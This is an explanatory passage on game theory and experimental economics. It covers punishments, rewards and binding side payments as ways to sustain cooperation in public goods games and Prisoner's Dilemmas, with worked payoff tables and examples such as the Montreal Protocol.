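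Two people read the teams' chats and classified the teams' reasons for punishing. Teams punished because others had contributed little and because they were angry or enjoyed it. Emotion was the only reason that consistently predicted retaliation, which suggests that players were not retaliating to deter future punishment. The design also made deterrence difficult, because players received new identifying letters every round and could not easily build a reputation for retaliating.

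The experiment had no condition in which players could punish but not retaliate, so it can't show how much retaliation reduced cooperation. With only 10 or 12 groups in each condition, it could also have missed a moderate benefit of punishment.

### Why rewards suit the few and threats suit everyone

Rewards are less likely than punishments to provoke anger, but someone has to keep paying for them. Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, worked out when rewards therefore cost more than threats. She builds on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that people often need a "selective incentive" to act for their group, meaning one that treats those who contribute differently from those who don't.

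As in the contribution game, a reward and a penalty of the same size have the same effect on a person's choice. Their total costs differ because rewards go to those who cooperate and penalties to those who don't. If *k* of *n* people cooperate and each incentive costs *M*, rewards cost *Mk* in total and penalties cost *M*(*n* - *k*). For a group of 100 and incentives that cost 5 each, the totals are as follows.

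| Number who cooperate | Cost of rewards | Cost of penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 475 |
| 50 | 250 | 250 |
| 95 | 475 | 25 |

Rewards therefore take fewer resources than threats when fewer than half the group cooperate, and threats take fewer when more than half do. Oliver concludes that rewards suit goods that a few people can provide for everyone, such as lighting a fire in a cold lodge or lobbying a legislature. Threats suit goods that need almost everyone, such as a strike or protection from an epidemic. When a good needs about half the group, both take substantial resources, and she expects such efforts to be hard to organize.

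Oliver uses these costs to explain how organizations behave. It often takes little more to persuade someone to give a large amount than a small one, so fundraisers who rely on rewards concentrate on large donors. Volunteer groups likewise come to depend on a few very active members. The exception is a reward whose cost doesn't depend on how many people enjoy it, such as a performance by a famous singer at a protest rally.

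Threats can also lead to unstable enforcement. Suppose a city needs 90 percent of its children vaccinated and has slightly exceeded that. Pursuing the remaining parents isn't worth the cost, so the authorities stop enforcing the rule. Some parents then stop complying, and enforcement becomes worthwhile again. Oliver expects enforcement to rise and fall in cycles, unlike in the inspection game, where each side settles on a fixed rate of inspection or violation.

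Threats also cause resentment among people who still need to cooperate. Strikers who threaten a strikebreaker need his support against their employer, but the threat makes him less likely to give it willingly. If they drive him out, the strike loses a member. Oliver thinks this is why groups that depend on threats often have a strong ideology, such as class solidarity. The ideology gives members another reason to cooperate and makes punishment seem legitimate.

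Rewards become harder to distinguish from threats as cooperation spreads. If almost everyone receives a reward, people come to see it as a normal benefit of belonging to the group, and anyone who doesn't get it feels punished.

### Experiments with both punishment and reward

Experiments that offer both punishments and rewards partly test Oliver's argument. Sefton and colleagues studied 36 groups of four students. After ten ordinary rounds of a public goods game, most of the groups played ten more in which each player also received six tokens to keep or spend on the others. Some groups could use the tokens only to punish, some only to reward, and some to do either. Each token spent cost the giver 10 cents and raised or lowered the recipient's earnings by 10 cents.

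Nosenzo and Sefton report that players gave 59 percent of their tokens when they could reward one another, compared with 43 percent when they could neither reward nor punish. But by the final round, the groups with rewards were giving slightly less than the groups without them. Players used rewards more often than punishments at first, but their use of rewards declined faster.

This fits Oliver's argument, since rewards sustain contributions only if players keep paying them. Contributions held up better in the groups with punishment, and the groups with both punishment and rewards contributed and earned the most. But the evidence for punishment alone is weak, because Nosenzo and Sefton's later review lists this experiment among those in which one-for-one punishment was ineffective.

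Rand, Dreber and colleagues (2009) found in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* that rewards can last. Their 192 participants also played in groups of four, but for 50 rounds, without knowing when the game would end. Players kept the same identifying numbers throughout, so they could respond to what a particular person had done earlier. After each round, depending on the condition, they could spend 4 units to give another player 12, to take 12 from another player, or to do either.

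Contributions fell over time in groups that could neither punish nor reward, and stayed high in all the others. As the game went on, players punished less and rewarded more. Eight of the 11 groups that could only reward reached full contribution to the public good, and their members kept rewarding one another at a high rate.

By Oliver's reckoning, rewards should cost the most in this case. But when all four players reward one another, each spends 12 units and receives 36, a net gain of 24 units per round. Oliver's reasoning applies to someone who gives rewards but receives none, such as a fundraiser or an outside authority, and not to group members who exchange rewards worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver.

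The exchange of rewards is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma between each pair of players.

| | Other rewards | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Rewards** | 8, 8 | -4, 12 |
| **Does not** | 12, -4 | 0, 0 |

Because the pairs meet repeatedly, a player can stop rewarding someone who contributes too little to the public good. This saves her 4 units, whereas punishing would cost her 4. In the reward-only groups, below-average contributors were less likely to receive rewards than everyone else. Rand and colleagues suggest that people may punish one another mainly by withholding rewards, which is less likely to damage a relationship than an attack. As Oliver noted, when everyone normally receives a reward, the prospect of losing it can work as a threat.

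In repeated games run by Rand and colleagues, groups with rewards earned far more than groups with only punishment. Even the lowest-earning reward-only group earned more than the highest-earning punishment-only group. The researchers conclude that rewards produce better outcomes than punishment in repeated games. But players with rewards could earn up to 56 units per round, because every reward created 8 units, while players in punishment-only groups could earn at most 32. When the researchers measured earnings as a share of the maximum, they found no significant difference between punishment and reward.

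The advantage of rewards therefore depends on whether people can give help that benefits the recipient more than it burdens the giver. Rand and colleagues argue that they usually can, for example by helping a friend move or covering a shift for a sick colleague. When a reward is only a transfer of money, as in Sefton and colleagues' experiment, the recipient gains just what the giver pays.

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why rewards lasted in one experiment and faded in the other. Nosenzo and Sefton emphasize the value of a reward relative to its cost. Other experiments in which rewards were worth only what they cost also found weak effects, while a second experiment in which rewards were worth three times their cost found strong ones. Rand and colleagues instead emphasize that their players could recognize one another from round to round. In the supplement to Jin and colleagues'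 meta-analysis, rewards had a larger effect in repeated games than in one-round games, but the difference was not statistically significant. The evidence is therefore somewhat stronger for the first explanation, though both factors may matter.

It is also unclear whether groups do better with both tools than with one. Rand and colleagues found that adding punishment to rewards raised neither contributions nor earnings. Among the 11 groups with both, those more willing to reward good contributors gave and earned more, while those more willing to punish low contributors gave no more than others. This is only a correlation, although it held after the researchers controlled for each group's first-round contributions. Alsobay and colleagues found that adding rewards to games with punishment made groups more efficient, even though the rewards were worth at most 1.5 times what they cost.

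Neither Sefton and colleagues nor Rand and colleagues tested Oliver's claim that rewards suit goods a few people can provide. In their games, each contribution adds the same amount to the public good regardless of how many others contribute, so a few contributors are never enough. A fairer test would use a game in which the first few contributions produce most of the benefit.

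## Side payments that make cooperation worthwhile

A side payment is a transfer that one player promises another in return for a certain choice. If the second player believes the promise, it changes his payoffs before he decides. Group members who reward one another usually do so only after everyone has acted.

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase gave the classic argument for side payments. Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner’s Dilemma Game*, summarize his example of a rancher whose cattle stray onto a farmer's land and do more damage than the rancher gains. Suppose the cattle destroy crops worth 300 and the rancher gains 200 by letting them roam. If the law allows this, the farmer can pay him between 200 and 300 to keep them away, and both end up better off. If the law forbids it, the cattle stay away too, because the rancher would not pay 300 for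 permission worth only 200 to him. The law determines whether the farmer has to pay, but the outcome is efficient either way, as long as bargaining costs nothing, property rights are clear and both sides know the facts.

In a social dilemma, each player is like the farmer in losing when the other refuses to cooperate, and like the rancher in gaining when she refuses herself.

### Promises in the contribution game

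Suppose both players are contributing. If one stops, he gains 2 and the other loses 3, so she can pay him between 2 and 3 to continue and still be better off than if he stopped. Jackson and Wilkie point out that anything above 2 would be a gift. The same is true with the roles reversed, so suppose each makes a binding promise to pay the other 2 for contributing.

| Promises of 2 | Other contributes | Other does not |
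|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Does not** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

When both contribute, the two payments cancel. A player who contributes alone now gets 1 instead of -1, because she collects 2 and owes nothing. Mutual contribution is now an equilibrium, since a player who stops contributing still gets 2 and so gains nothing. Contributing is also weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. If each promises 2.5 instead, a lone contributor and a lone refuser both get 1.5, and contributing is strictly better whatever the other player does.

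The promise affects its recipient as a reward from an outsider would, lowering both greed and fear by 2. Both players need to receive a promise because, as Goranko proves for games in general, an offer of this kind never changes how the payer ranks her own choices.

Deposits can replace promises. If each player leaves 2.5 with a third party, who gives it to the other player if the depositor refuses to contribute, the payoffs are the same as with the 2.5 promises. Charness and colleagues mention the performance bonds and escrow accounts (money held by a neutral party) that are standard in construction and real estate. Jackson and Wilkie note that if the other side has given nothing in return, a court may not enforce a promise that depends only on the promiser's own conduct.

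All of this requires that players can observe each other's choices and cannot back out of their promises. Two business partners may manage that, but the residents of Eugene could hardly do it, since each would have to know how thousands of neighbours had travelled to work.

### Matching offers

Donors often promise to give if somebody else does. Jackson and Wilkie's examples are public radio fundraisers, in which one donor matches whatever others give during a certain period, and employers who match their employees' gifts to charity. A matching offer lowers the price of the public good. If a large donor matches every dollar a listener gives, a dollar's worth of programmes costs the listener 50 cents.

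The economist Joel Guttman built a theory of collective action on this idea. In *Understanding Collective Action* (1978), he predicted that identical, fully informed people would provide the efficient amount of a public good without coercion. *A Non-Cournot Model of Voluntary Collective Action* (1982) describes the process in two steps. Each person first announces a matching rate, the amount she will add for each unit that someone else gives directly. Each person then decides how much to give directly, knowing everyone's rates.

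In the four-player public goods game, a token normally returns 0.4 to the player who gives it. If each of the other three players matches her gifts at a rate of *b*, her token brings 1 + 3*b* tokens into the project and returns 0.4 × (1 + 3*b*) to her. That is more than the token she gave if *b* is above one half. At a rate of 1, each token she gives brings in four and returns 1.6 to her. This equals what one token normally returns to the whole group, so she weighs the group's benefit when she decides. If each player gives 5 tokens directly and spends her other 15 on matching, all 80 tokens go into the project.

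In Guttman's model, the matching rate approaches 1 when people's demand for the public good does not depend on their income. If they want more of the good as they get richer, matching is less worthwhile and the group provides less of the good.

Once a matching offer has persuaded others to give, the person who made it would save money by breaking it. Guttman replies that he has in mind people who deal with each other indefinitely, so someone who breaks an offer gains once but isn't believed the next time. However, this kind of long-run incentive can sustain cooperation even without matching. Matching still makes the terms of cooperation explicit, and a donor can also commit herself by signing a contract.

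He also considered a version in which only one player makes an offer and the other responds. That player gets the better share of the gains, so the other would rather answer with an offer of his own. This is why all players in the main model announce their rates at the same time.

Guttman tested his matching theory experimentally in *Matching behavior and collective action. Some experimental evidence*. The standard theory of voluntary giving predicts that people give less when others give more, since they can enjoy the good at others' expense. Guttman instead found a positive relation between individual contributions. Matching would produce this pattern, but so would a social norm of giving if others give, so the finding is clearer evidence against the standard theory than for his own.

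### The compensation mechanism

The economist Hal Varian (1994) described a more general procedure, the compensation mechanism, in *A Solution to the Problem of Externalities When Agents Are Well-Informed*. It suits situations in which people know how much they help or harm one another. In the full version, each person announces what she thinks the right payments are. The payments she faces depend on the other person's announcement, so she can't set her own price. She also pays a penalty if the two announcements disagree.

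In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a simpler version is enough:

1. Each player names an amount that she will pay the other for contributing. Both do this at the same time, and the promises are binding.
2. Both players see the two amounts and then choose whether to contribute.
3. Each player pays what she promised if the other contributed.

What self-interested players would promise depends on how promises affect the second step. The thresholds are the same as for a penalty. A promise above 2 ensures that the recipient contributes, one below 1 changes nothing, and one in between makes him contribute only if he expects the other player to refuse.

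Suppose she expects him to promise her 2. If she promises him 2 and he contributes, she gets 2. If she promises 2.5, he contributes, but she pays 0.5 more than necessary and gets 1.5. If she promises 1.5, he prefers not to contribute when she does, and she then gets 1, the -1 from contributing alone plus his payment of 2. Promises of 2 followed by mutual contribution therefore form a subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning that each player's plan is a best response at every step, including steps they don't expect to reach.

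Charness and colleagues give general conditions, which Qin had derived in 2002, for a pair of promises to produce cooperation in such an equilibrium. In the contribution game, only the pair of 2 and 2 meets them. But when fear is larger than greed, a whole range of promises does. An earlier variant of the game had greed of 1 and fear of 2. There, any promises between 1 and 2 qualify, and promises of 1.5 each have this effect:

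| Fear of 2, greed of 1, promises of 1.5 | Other contributes | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Contributes** | 2, 2 | -0.5, 1.5 |
| **Does not** | 1.5, -0.5 | 0, 0 |

The result is a Stag Hunt, as with the penalty of 1.5 in that variant, so each player still needs some confidence that the other will cooperate.

Guttman's and Varian's schemes both restrict the promises players can make. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) note in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* how narrow their contracts are. The next section explains why players who can write any contract may not choose the efficient ones.

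### Pledging a share of one's payoff

Instead of paying for particular choices, players can agree in advance to give each other a fixed share of whatever they earn. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) studied such pledges with artificial agents in view, because such agents may lack the norms and institutions that help people cooperate. The arithmetic is the same for people. If each of *n* players keeps a share *s* of her payoff and divides the rest equally among the others, she ends with

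*s* × (her own payoff) + (1 - *s*)/(*n* - 1) × (the sum of the others' payoffs).

In the contribution game, mutual contribution still gives each player 2, because the two transfers are equal. A player who refuses while the other contributes keeps 4*s* and bears part of the other's loss, so she gets 5*s* - 1. This is no more than 2 if *s* is at most 0.6, so each player has to pledge at least 40 percent. At exactly 40 percent, a lone contributor gets 1 and a lone refuser gets 2, the same as when each promises the other 2. If both pledge half, each gets half of the total and so wants the total to be as large as possible.

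Larger groups may need much larger pledges. In the standard public goods game, a player who gives a token loses 1 - *m*, where *m* is the marginal per capita return, and every other player gains *m*. By the formula, her payoff after the transfers rises by *m* - *s*, where *s* is the share she keeps, so she gains by giving only if *s* is smaller than *m*. Each player has to pledge more than 60 percent in a group of four with a return of 0.4, and more than 90 percent in a group of sixteen with a return of 0.1. Penalties per token would have to exceed the same percentages to make giving dominant in these games.

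Willis and colleagues found that players can sometimes pledge less of their payoffs by choosing the recipients carefully. In two of their three-player games, a player gains 1 by refusing to cooperate. Cooperating would give 1.5 to each of the other two players in the first game, and 3 to a single neighbour in the second. If everyone shares equally with everyone else, cooperation is worthwhile in either game only if players keep at most 60 percent of their payoffs. But in the second game, only one other person's choice affects each player, so she can pledge her share to that person alone and keep 75 percent.

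An agreement to share earnings doesn't have to list what each player must do in every situation, and nobody needs to check who contributed. Willis and colleagues give the example of villagers who overuse a forest and could agree to share the wood they cut. But players must be able to measure and transfer their payoffs, which is easier with timber than with clean air or free time. A villager who hides part of her harvest also shares less than she pledged.

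### Promises that nobody has to pay

An outsider may want the players to cooperate but have no power to fine them or change the rules. In *K-Implementation*, Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011) asked how much she would have to spend if she could only promise money for certain outcomes. The players must believe her promises, and she must be able to see what they choose. The only other assumption is that players avoid dominated choices, which are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse.

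In one example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. A user alone on the fast provider gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half of what a lone user would get there. An outsider wants them to choose different providers, so she promises to pay the first user 10 if both choose the fast one, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one.

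| After the promises | Second chooses fast | Second chooses slow |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses fast** | 13, 3 | 6, 4 |
| **First chooses slow** | 4, 6 | 2, 12 |

Choosing the fast provider is now the dominant strategy for the first user, and choosing the slow one is dominant for the second. They choose different providers, so the outsider doesn't have to make either of the promised payments.

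The compensation for lone contributors described earlier is a promise of this kind. In the first Stag Hunt example, a lone contributor gets -2. A promise of 3 raises that to 1, which is more than the 0 from mutual refusal. Contributing is then dominant, so both players contribute and nobody collects. The outsider pays nothing unless one player refuses by mistake, but must be able to pay 3 if that happens.

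In the contribution game, insurance isn't enough, because a player who is certain the other will contribute still gains 2 by refusing. To get both players to contribute, the outsider must match that gain by paying each of them 2 when they do, for a total of 4. She must also promise at least 1 to a lone contributor.

Monderer and Tennenholtz prove the general rule that the least an outsider must spend to make an outcome dominant is the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. This sum is zero exactly when the outcome is already a Nash equilibrium. An outsider whose promises are credible can therefore get players to choose an existing equilibrium without paying anything, but must pay to get them to choose any other outcome.

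An outsider who paid each of the two players 2 in the contribution game would spend 4 in total. The players can avoid the need for that spending by promising to pay each other 2 instead.

### Experiments with side payments

The first laboratory tests of Coase's argument, in the 1980s, used problems in which one person controlled the outcome and others could pay her. Charness and colleagues report that participants generally reached good agreements. A Prisoner's Dilemma is harder, because both players have to be paid and neither knows what the other will offer.

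In 1999, James Andreoni and Hal Varian published the first test of the compensation mechanism in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Their players had different payoffs, shown here as Charness and colleagues report them.

| Andreoni and Varian's game | Second cooperates | Second refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 6, 7 | 0, 11 |
| **First refuses** | 9, 0 | 3, 4 |

Whatever the other does, the first player gains 3 by refusing to cooperate, and the second gains 4. If the first promises the second 4 for cooperating, and the second promises the first 3, both are indifferent between cooperating and refusing. If each promises one unit more, cooperating is strictly dominant for both. The cooperation rate was 26 percent when players could not make promises and 50 percent when they could.

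Charness and colleagues chose three games in which fear was larger than greed, so that the equilibrium promises would produce a Stag Hunt rather than a game with a dominant choice. They expected this to make cooperation harder. The 144 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each played 25 rounds, and a computer randomly re-paired them within groups of four for each round. For each game, 32 people could promise payments for cooperation before choosing, and 16 could not.

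| Cooperation rate | Without promises | With promises |
|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Game 2 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Game 3 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

The promises increased cooperation in all three games, by a factor of three to four. About 68 percent of the pairs of promises were large enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium, so most players understood roughly how much they had to offer. However, the players were unusual, because the researchers had recruited students with high grades or scientific majors in the hope of seeing more of the predicted offers.

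Cooperation was least common when the promises were too small to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium. It was 10 to 25 percentage points higher when at least one player was exactly indifferent, and another 18 to 38 points higher when both strictly preferred to cooperate if the other did. An indifferent player can cooperate or refuse without changing her own payoff, and Charness and colleagues suggest that some refuse in order to punish a partner who offered the bare minimum. In the contribution game, this would favour promises of 2.5 over promises of 2. If both players make the larger promises, they cost no more, because the payments still cancel.

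Cooperation also depended on how the two players' promises compared. In Game 1, among promises that theory predicts will work, both players cooperated 77 percent of the time when the promises were equal, 52 percent when the promises brought their final payoffs closer together, and 40 percent when the promises moved them further apart. In a statistical analysis of all three games, a player was more likely to cooperate the more she was offered, but the amount she had offered made no clear difference. Narrowing the gap in payoffs made her more likely to cooperate only when it also raised her own payoff, so a general dislike of inequality doesn't explain the pattern.

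Comparing sessions with and without promises gives good evidence that letting players promise side payments raises cooperation. Comparisons between different promises are weaker evidence, since players chose the amounts themselves and generous players may also have been more cooperative. The computer enforced every promise, so the experiments did not test how people behave when a partner might not pay.

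Charness and colleagues also warn that firms could use side payments to collude. Two competitors face a Prisoner's Dilemma when both would profit from high prices but each is tempted to undercut the other. Side payments could help them keep prices high, at their customers' expense.

### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have used side payments on a large scale to protect the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy ozone. Each country's cuts protect everyone, but its own industry and consumers bear most of the cost, so a government may prefer to leave the cuts to others.

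Cost was a particular obstacle for developing countries, which had used little of these chemicals but needed refrigeration and air conditioning as they grew richer. The original treaty gave them ten extra years to comply. In 1990, the members agreed to add a Multilateral Fund, through which industrialized countries pay the agreed "incremental costs" of compliance, the extra cost of switching to other chemicals and equipment. This is Coase's argument applied to governments, because the richer countries expected to lose more from continued CFC use in China and India than they would spend helping those countries switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

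The treaty also restricted members' trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside. This lowered the payoff from staying out and stopped producers from moving to a non-member country and exporting from there. An outsider loses little when few countries have joined, since it can trade with the rest, but it loses most of the market when most have joined. Joining therefore becomes more attractive as membership grows, as in a Stag Hunt, so payments that bring in the first reluctant countries also put pressure on the others.

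Every member of the United Nations had ratified the treaty by 2009. It is hard to tell how much the payments contributed, because developing countries faced the trade restrictions at the same time, and chemical companies were developing substitutes that made compliance cheaper. The payments may also have kept the trade restrictions from seeming like coercion of poorer countries by richer ones, while the restrictions closed off a market that would have been profitable for any country that stayed out.

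## Why freely chosen side payments can fail

The promises of 2 in the previous section lead to mutual contribution partly because the only promise each player can make is to pay the other for contributing. Jackson and Wilkie asked which promises players would make if they could write any binding contract. They found that in many games, including the contribution game, self-interested players do not choose the promises that lead to an efficient outcome.

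Their model has two stages. In the first, all players simultaneously announce what they will pay one another. A promise can depend on everyone's choices, including the promiser's own, so in a game with two players and two choices each, a player can name a separate sum for each of the four cells of the payoff table. The sums can't be negative, since that would mean taking money from the other player. In the second stage, everyone knows the promises and plays the game with the resulting payoffs.

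### A more profitable promise

Suppose he promises her 2 for contributing, as before. She promises him 1.1 for every contribution either of them makes, instead of matching his promise. She owes him 2.2 if both contribute, 1.1 if either contributes alone and nothing if neither does.

| After both promises | He contributes | He does not |
|---|---|---|
| **She contributes** | 1.8, 2.2 | -0.1, 3.1 |
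| **She does not** | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

Refusing is now dominant for her. He can see this, so he contributes to get 0.1 rather than 0. She gets 2.9 instead of the 2 she would get if both contributed, and their total falls from 4 to 3. With a promise of 1.01 per contribution, she would get 2.99.

The scheme can backfire if she doesn't also offer to pay him when she contributes herself. If she offered 1.1 only for his contribution, his promise of 2 would make contributing at least as good for her as refusing, whatever he did. He could then count on her to contribute and refuse himself, leaving her with 1. Promising to pay him if she contributes convinces him that she will refuse. This helps her because a smaller payment will persuade him to contribute when he expects her to refuse. He then loses only 1 by contributing, compared with 2 when she contributes.

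The other player can make the same offer. If both promise 1.1 for every contribution by either player, the payments cancel in every cell of the payoff table. This restores the original game, in which both refuse to contribute.

### The solo payoff

A player's solo payoff is the most she can guarantee herself when only she can make promises. A payoff is guaranteed if she gets at least that much in every equilibrium of the game her promises create.

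In the contribution game, the solo payoff is 3. She refuses to contribute, promises him slightly more than 1 if he contributes, and keeps the rest of her 4. Strictly, she can get as close to 3 as she likes but not reach it, because a payment of exactly 1 would leave him indifferent. She can't do better by contributing herself, because he could then get 4 by refusing. She would have to leave him at least 4, and the two never have more than 4 between them.

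Jackson and Wilkie proved that, with two players, an equilibrium of the original game survives the promise stage if and only if it gives each player at least her solo payoff. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) also summarizes this theorem.

Suppose first that an equilibrium gives her less than her solo payoff. For each outcome, she can promise to pay back whatever he has promised her. This cancels his promises, and she can then add the promises she would have made on her own. Doing so secures her solo payoff, so she has no reason to accept less.

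Now suppose that the equilibrium gives both players at least their solo payoffs, and that neither promises anything. If one of them makes a promise, the players can respond by playing whichever equilibrium of the new game is worst for her. By the definition of the solo payoff, that equilibrium gives her no more than her solo payoff, so she gains nothing from the promise.

The first half of the proof also applies to other games. Whatever promises the two players settle on, each must end up with at least her solo payoff, or she would change her promise. We can therefore compare the sum of the solo payoffs with the game's largest total payoff. Here is the comparison for the three games in the first section.

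| Game | Solo payoff of each player | Sum | Largest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution game | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Chicken | 6 | 12 | 8 |

In the contribution game, the players would need 6 but have at most 4. No pair of definite promises is stable, including both players promising 2 and neither promising anything. An equilibrium is possible only if the players choose their promises at random.

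Side payments work much better in the Stag Hunt. She can promise to pay him 2.1 if he contributes and she refuses, which makes contributing dominant for him. She then contributes too, so she gets 4 and never has to pay. Mutual contribution survives because it gives both players their solo payoff. Mutual refusal gives them 0, so it does not survive.

In Chicken, free promises can ruin a game that already has an efficient equilibrium. Geffner and colleagues give an uneven version in which two drivers get these payoffs:

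| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **First goes straight** | 2, 0 | -10, -10 |

The highest total payoff, 3, comes when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, and this outcome is an equilibrium. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 only if this happens. Swerving while he goes straight would then leave her with -19, which is worse than a crash, so going straight is dominant for her. The second driver therefore swerves, and she gets 2 instead of 1 without paying anything, while he gets 0 instead of 2.

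### Why earlier schemes looked more hopeful

Guttman's matching offers and Varian's compensation mechanism reach efficient outcomes because they restrict what players can promise. A player can reward or match what someone else gives, but she can't promise payments that depend on her own contribution. Jackson and Wilkie point out that players have a strict incentive to use a wider range of contracts if they can, and that the outcome is then inefficient.

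The laboratory experiments in the previous section also restricted players to promising payments for the other player's cooperation. Their results are good evidence for the restricted schemes, but they don't show whether people would make self-serving promises if they could.

Jackson and Wilkie allow that efficiency may still be possible where free contracting fails. They expect other institutions to appear, such as limits on the contracts people may write, or third parties who hold bonds or settle disputes. A court's refusal to enforce promises that depend only on the promiser's own conduct may be one such limit, since her promise to pay if she contributed made her scheme safe.

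However, narrow promises do not work in every game. In *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026) studied payments that depend only on whether the recipient sticks to an agreed plan. They prove that, for at least one two-player game, no such payments can support the best outcome as an equilibrium of the two-stage game. This is because a player who would lose by withdrawing her payment alone, or by changing her choice alone, may gain by doing both.

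### Three or more players

With two players, either can cancel all of the other's promises by handing the money back. This no longer works with a third player, because two players can promise each other payments that don't involve the third. If those promises are large enough, the third player can't afford to bribe either of the others to depart from the plan.

Jackson and Wilkie's result for larger groups is therefore more favourable. With three or more players, every efficient combination of choices can be an equilibrium outcome, as Yamada (2003) summarizes it in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*. But Yamada points out that this result relies on players being able to promise any amount, however little they own. A promise is unlikely to deter others if they know the player can't pay it.

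The pattern reverses if players negotiate contracts and then decide whether to sign them. In *Confining the Coase Theorem*, Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016) find that with two players, all equilibria that meet a consistency condition are efficient. With more than two players who can stay out of the negotiations, in some situations all such equilibria are inefficient.

In the four-player public goods game described earlier, three players gain by pledging their tokens even if the fourth stays out. The fourth then gets 44, compared with 32 if she joins them. So a player who expects the others to reach an agreement without her prefers to stay out.

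### Promises that the other player can turn down

In Jackson and Wilkie's model, a player can't respond to the other's promise before it takes effect. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) objects that simultaneous announcements trivialize the negotiation, which is the most important part of many real cases. Several proposed fixes give the other player a way to respond.

Yamada lets players reject payments, and uses the contribution game to show that the timing of the rejection matters. In his first version, each player announces which payments they will accept in each outcome, without knowing what the other has promised. Mutual contribution still fails. At least one player, say player 1, would get 2 or less from it. Refusing to contribute while player 2 contributes would otherwise give her 4, so she is deterred only if she has promised him a payment in that outcome and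 he has agreed to accept it. But she can do better by cutting that payment to 1.5 and rejecting everything he offers. She then refuses to contribute, he contributes, and she gets 2.5.

In Yamada's second version, a player's acceptance can depend on what the other has promised. Each player accepts only the agreed promise, so a self-serving promise has no effect and the players fall back on mutual refusal. Mutual contribution can then be an equilibrium. In a fuller version, promises lapse unless everyone accepts them. That version works for any number of players and, in games like this one, even if nobody can promise more than she earns.

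Liu and colleagues reach a similar result with a mediator, who offers each player a package of payments and a required choice that she must accept or reject as a whole. This prevents a player from using payments to hold others to the plan while departing from it herself. The outcome with the largest total payoff can then be an equilibrium in any finite game, but the mechanism requires a third party with the power to bind people's choices as well as their money.

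### Committing in small steps

Geffner and colleagues first consider a simpler remedy, letting any player cancel all promises before the game begins. This would work, but they think it unrealistic to let one player void another's binding contract. Their main proposal is for players to make promises in rounds, with a cap on how much each can promise per round. After every round, the players vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, they play the game with the promises made so far.

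They illustrate the method with this game:

| | Second chooses A | Second chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First chooses A** | 0, 0 | -2, -2 |
| **First chooses B** | -2, -2 | 10, -3 |

The only equilibrium is for both to choose A, which gives them nothing. If both choose B, they have 7 between them, but the first player has to share it.

If promises were unlimited, the first player would share very little. She could promise the second player 2.1 if he chooses B and she chooses A, and 1.1 if both choose B. B would then be dominant for him, so both would choose it, and she would get 8.9 and he would get -1.9. He would have been better off if nobody could make promises.

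Suppose instead that nobody can promise more than 1 per round for any outcome. In each of six rounds, the first player promises to pay the second player 1 more if both choose B.

| Rounds completed | Payoffs if both choose B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10, -3 |
| 1 | 9, -2 |
| 2 | 8, -1 |
| 3 | 7, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 2 |
| 6 | 4, 3 |

They then stop, choose B and get 4 and 3. If either player departs from this plan, both stop at once and choose A. She would like to stop after the second round and keep 8, but he would then choose A, and she would get nothing.

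The threat is credible because choosing A remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who switches to B alone loses 2, and a single promise of at most 1 can't make up for that. She would need a second round of self-serving promises to break the equilibrium, and the other player can vote to stop before that round begins. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks in which each side gives up its weapons a few at a time, so neither is ever exposed to a sudden attack.

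Their theorem covers all finite games with a "non-degenerate" equilibrium, which roughly means one that small changes in the payoffs don't destroy. If a division of the game's largest total payoff gives every player strictly more than she gets in that equilibrium, the players can reach this division in a subgame perfect equilibrium, provided the cap is small enough.

The exceptions are games in which even a tiny promise can destroy the original equilibrium. In one example, both players get 5 in the original equilibrium and could get 6 each. Each is indifferent between her equilibrium choice and another one, so the first player can break the tie with a promise of any size. The first player then ends up with 9 and the second with 2.

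A second theorem covers players who can't pay each other but can promise to destroy some of their own money. They can still reach any outcome that is strictly better for everyone than the original equilibrium. In the contribution game with a cap of 0.5, both players promise in each of five rounds to destroy another 0.5 if they refuse while the other contributes. This creates the same Stag Hunt as a penalty of 2.5 for refusing alone, so mutual contribution becomes an equilibrium. Mutual refusal remains an equilibrium throughout, so it can serve as the threat.

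Both theorems guarantee that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will find it. If they can pay each other, any division of the 4 that leaves both with something is possible, so they may disagree about which to aim for. Geffner and colleagues suggest settling this with a default, such as an equal split. A lower cap also means more rounds, and the players have to follow the plan correctly in all of them.

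### Pledging losses instead of payments

*Preplay Losing Contracts* (Fligler, 2026) uses promised losses more directly. Before the game, players can sign a contract under which anyone who refuses to cooperate gives something up, and nobody else receives it.

In his version of the prisoners' story, the two suspects meet before the interrogation and agree that whoever confesses will serve six extra years.

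| Own sentence in years | Other stays silent | Other confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 1 | 10 |
| Confess, no contract | 0 | 5 |
| Confess, with contract | 6 | 11 |

Without the contract, confessing saves a suspect one year or five, depending on what the other does. With it, staying silent is always better, so both stay silent and avoid the extra years. For this to work, the loss the contract imposes for confessing must exceed five years, the same threshold as for an outside penalty.

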